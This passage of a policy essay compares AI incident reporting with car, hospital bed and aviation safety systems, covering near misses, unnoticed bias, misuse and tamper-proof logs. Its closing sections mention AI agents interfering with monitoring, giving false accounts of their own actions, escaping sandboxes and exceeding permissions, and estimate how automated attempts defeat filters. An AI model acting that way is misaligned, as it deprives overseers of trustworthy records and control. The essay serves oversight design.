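General-purpose AI in the United States also has no regulator like NHTSA, which has power over both reports and repairs. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators may be able to deal with many of the risks that incident reports uncover, without new powers specific to AI. Driverless cars support their argument, because NHTSA relied on a 1966 law that covers defective car equipment of any kind. No such law covers a model that drafts letters, summarises files and talks to people in distress, and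 its developer can usually decide for itself whether a repair has worked.

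## Harms for which reports come too late or are never filed

Even a regulator with NHTSA's powers needs somebody to tell it about a hazard in time to prevent more harm. The FDA could learn from bed rail deaths because they happened one at a time over two decades. An AI system could do enormous damage in its first accident, or do harm that nobody notices.

### When the first accident is very large

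Suppose an AI agent that helps run an electricity grid cuts off power to several states in midwinter. The regulator might receive an excellent report, but hundreds of people could already be dead.

To get an earlier warning, the regulator would have to collect near misses and precursors. A precursor is an event or condition that makes a serious accident more likely, such as a safeguard that stops working on a day when nothing else goes wrong. Large accidents often require several safeguards to fail together, and partial failures are much more common. If a system has three safeguards and each fails independently in one risky situation out of 100, then in a million such situations

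all three fail 1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1 time, and

exactly two fail 1,000,000 × 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 ≈ 300 times.

If the safeguards fail independently, the regulator could therefore expect about 300 warnings for every disaster, provided that somebody noticed and reported them. But a new model that is capable enough to get round one safeguard may be able to get round all three, and a disaster could then happen with no earlier near miss to report. In that case, the developer would have to find the weakness before release.

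### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation began collecting reports of near misses nationally after a crash that an earlier incident had foreshadowed. A United Airlines crew had that incident in October 1974 and told the airline, which had no way to share the information with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

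The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, as a pilots' association explains in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through the system:

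1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in an account of an unsafe event or condition.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. An analyst may telephone the reporter for details.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can correct it.
4. Staff remove everything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
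5. Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public database.

People who report also get some protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

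NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received nearly 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Many of the alerts concern small repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

NASA cannot order repairs, and reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then counted 15,214 close encounters there between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes from October 2021 to December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in 85 of these, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet (460 m) apart horizontally and less than 200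 feet (60 m) vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial operations in the same period, or about 62 for each close encounter.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently, take timely action, or act on recommendations from local controllers.

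A long run of near misses can make a dangerous practice look safe. Controllers at Reagan National Airport (DCA) often relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the practice had worked so often that it was harder for a controller to notice when it was going wrong. Staff at an AI company could similarly stop worrying about an agent that has exceeded its permissions ten times without doing damage.

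### Near misses in the bed reports and in AI law

Of the 691 entrapments in the FDA's files at the start of 2006, 158 (23 per cent) were near misses. There were more than two and a half times as many deaths as near misses, whereas Cruise's driverless cars had over 200 near misses for every collision with a pedestrian. Some of the difference may be real, because a frail patient who gets trapped alone at night is likely to die before anyone comes. But nurses usually had no duty to report a patient they had freed unharmed, so the FDA probably never heard about most of these cases. It could have learned the position of the rail and the size of the gap from each one, and questioned a living witness.

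AI laws mostly leave near misses out too.

| Rule or collection | Status | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Binding, partly postponed | Excluded |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding, New York's from January 2027 | Only deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Federal practices for agents in training and testing | Voluntary | Included as a separate category |
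| AI Incident Database | Public collection | Included |

An earlier version of New York's law would have covered events that had not yet led to harm, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. GovAI wants to make reporting near misses compulsory and to extend its proposed independent investigations to the most serious ones.

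Requiring a report whenever any safeguard failed would produce far more reports than officials could read. In the example with three safeguards, exactly one would fail about 29,000 times in a million risky situations. A rule that required a report only when a single safeguard was left would produce about 300. The developer could keep records of the other failures, send the regulator a regular count and explain any sharp rise.

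AI companies would also need to hear from their own staff, since often only the engineers who saw a near miss will know about it. On this point, Illinois's law comes closest to the aviation model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. Covered employees can also call a state hotline. But an internal report may stay inside the company, as the United Airlines crew's did in 1974, and another developer with the same weakness would then learn nothing from it.

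Near-miss reports also have to arrive quickly to be useful. Developers took weeks or months to notice several of the 2026 incidents, and they may have released a more capable model in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* describes how governments risk locking in ineffective policies if they respond too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Near misses give governments some evidence before a disaster, but officials must be willing to act on it when nobody has been hurt.

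### Harm that nobody notices

Reports of any kind depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Suppose employers use AI software to screen job applicants, and it rejects 50 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another group that is equally well qualified. Of a million applicants from the second group, it rejects 520,000, which is 20,000 more than it would at the first group's rate. None of the 520,000 can tell whether they would have got through if they had belonged to the first group.

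Some researchers argue for compulsory reporting of every incident, however minor, because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, small harms can add up to severe harm. This would work for small but visible harms, but it would not help the job applicants, who have no incident to report.

An audit could find the difference without a complaint from anybody. The auditor would take a random sample of decisions and compare the rejection rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points, using the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, the auditor would need about

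(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

applicants from each group. An employer with a few hundred applicants a year could never see the pattern, just as a single hospital could not see the pattern in bed deaths. The software's developer or a regulator could find it by combining many employers' decisions.

In practice, an auditor would not know whether the groups were equally qualified, so a gap in rejection rates might reflect either a difference in experience or bias. The auditor could also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's group. If the results consistently favor one group, qualifications cannot be the reason. Invented applications may be unlike real ones, though, so the two methods work best together. Both require access to the software, and comparing rejection rates also requires information about applicants that employers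 may not collect or be allowed to share.

Slow changes in what people believe are harder still to study. If millions of people ask chatbots about history, medicine or politics, small errors that all lean in one direction could gradually mislead a large part of the population, even though no single conversation would look like an incident. Researchers could ask the same people factual questions every year and compare heavy chatbot users with light ones, but the two groups probably differed to begin with.

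A developer could get better evidence by releasing an update to a random half of its users and then asking both halves the same questions. Because the halves were chosen at random, the update would be the likely cause of any sizeable difference in their answers. The trial would have to come before the general release, while there was still a group without the update. It could miss effects that take years to appear or that spread when users talk to other people. The developer would also be experimenting on what people believe, which should require their consent.

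Studies of this kind must also define which changes in belief count as harm. An auditor can check whether people have become less accurate about the dose of a common painkiller. But a change of mind about taxation may result from a good argument, and few people would want a government agency to decide whether it did. The studies should therefore stick largely to questions with known answers, even though some of the most important effects may be on other questions.

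Mengesha and colleagues compare the general problem with epidemiology, where exposure is also hard to measure and reporting is patchy. Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is without waiting for a complete count. The EU already requires some providers to collect and analyse data on their systems in use, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify a method of analysis. A provider could therefore comply by counting complaints, which would miss the rejected applicants.

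### Deliberate misuse

Bed rail reports describe accidents, but a report about AI may describe a fraud or an attack that someone planned. The developer can then reasonably argue that the criminal is to blame, not the product.

The rules for beds cover some misuse. The FDA's limits on gaps also make rails less dangerous for patients whom staff wrongly restrain with them. A maker must report a death even if it blames the nurse, and makers of portable rails must meet requirements for the strap, which owners may fasten badly. In each case the regulator expected makers to deal with foreseeable mistakes by ordinary users. But those users meant no harm, so the bed rules offer little guidance on users who intend harm.

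AI laws go further, at least for the worst cases. The definitions of catastrophic risk in California and Illinois both include help with weapons, so lawmakers in both states have treated such misuse as a risk for the developer to manage as well as a crime. Openings in a bed rail have a 120 mm limit, but SB 53 sets no particular standard for how developers manage these risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage them.

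A limit would be harder to maintain, too. People's heads did not get narrower after the FDA chose 120 mm, but people who misuse AI look for ways round each new safeguard. Suppose a filter fails to stop one harmful request in 10,000. That may be good enough against accidents, but someone who automates 50,000 independent attempts has a

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99 per cent

chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how. A test of typical requests would say little about this danger. The tester would have to search for weaknesses as an attacker does, and repeat the search after each important change to the model or its safeguards.

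Reports of misuse are still useful because the same event can involve both a crime and a failed safeguard. The police need to know who committed the crime, while the developer and the regulator need to know which safeguard failed, whether the model's help made a difference, and whether other models have the same weakness. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD's reporting form already lists intentional misuse as a possible cause, alongside human error and relying too much on a system.

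Aviation's rules on confidential reports would need some changes to work for AI. Under the regulation reproduced by NASA (2016), the FAA may not use reports sent to NASA in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents or criminal offences. The exception for crimes stops pilots from escaping punishment for a crime by reporting it. If an AI law copied this exception, a developer that reported a customer's crime might lose its own protection, even though the law was meant to encourage such reports. A better rule would limit the exception to crimes committed by the person or company that files the report.

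A report of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker, as could an account of how agents escaped from a sandbox, so it should go to fewer people than a report about a bed. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, covers biological and cyber misuse and calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". Other developers and investigators could receive the technical details while the public received a summary.

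Developers will not know enough about much ordinary misuse to report it. A developer may never see what people do with an open-weight model, and a fraud victim may not know that the voice on the telephone was artificial. Surveys can provide some of the missing information. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-cloning fraud by combining census data with surveys of how often people encounter scams. The estimate would be rough, because some people cannot recognise a cloned voice, but it would not depend on each victim going to the police.

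### Records that an AI agent cannot change

Unlike a hospital bed, an AI agent can distort the record of an incident. Agents have interfered with monitoring and given false accounts of their own actions. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot alter, and they should check the agent's reports about itself against those records.

The developer can keep such records on a separate system, but it has an interest in how an investigation turns out, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports showed. For serious incidents, someone outside the company should hold a copy of the logs, or at least a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change. With a fingerprint, the developer would not have to hand over private conversations, but the fingerprint would be useless if the developer lost the originals.

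Organisations that agents come into contact with can keep their own records. KQED reports that Hugging Face, for example, detected and shut down the intrusion into its systems without OpenAI's help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also look beyond their own logs, by checking media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents and by giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

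Records held by other organisations cover only what an agent does outside the developer's computers. If an agent misbehaves during an internal test and never contacts another organisation, only the developer will have evidence of it, so any independent copy has to be arranged before the test begins.
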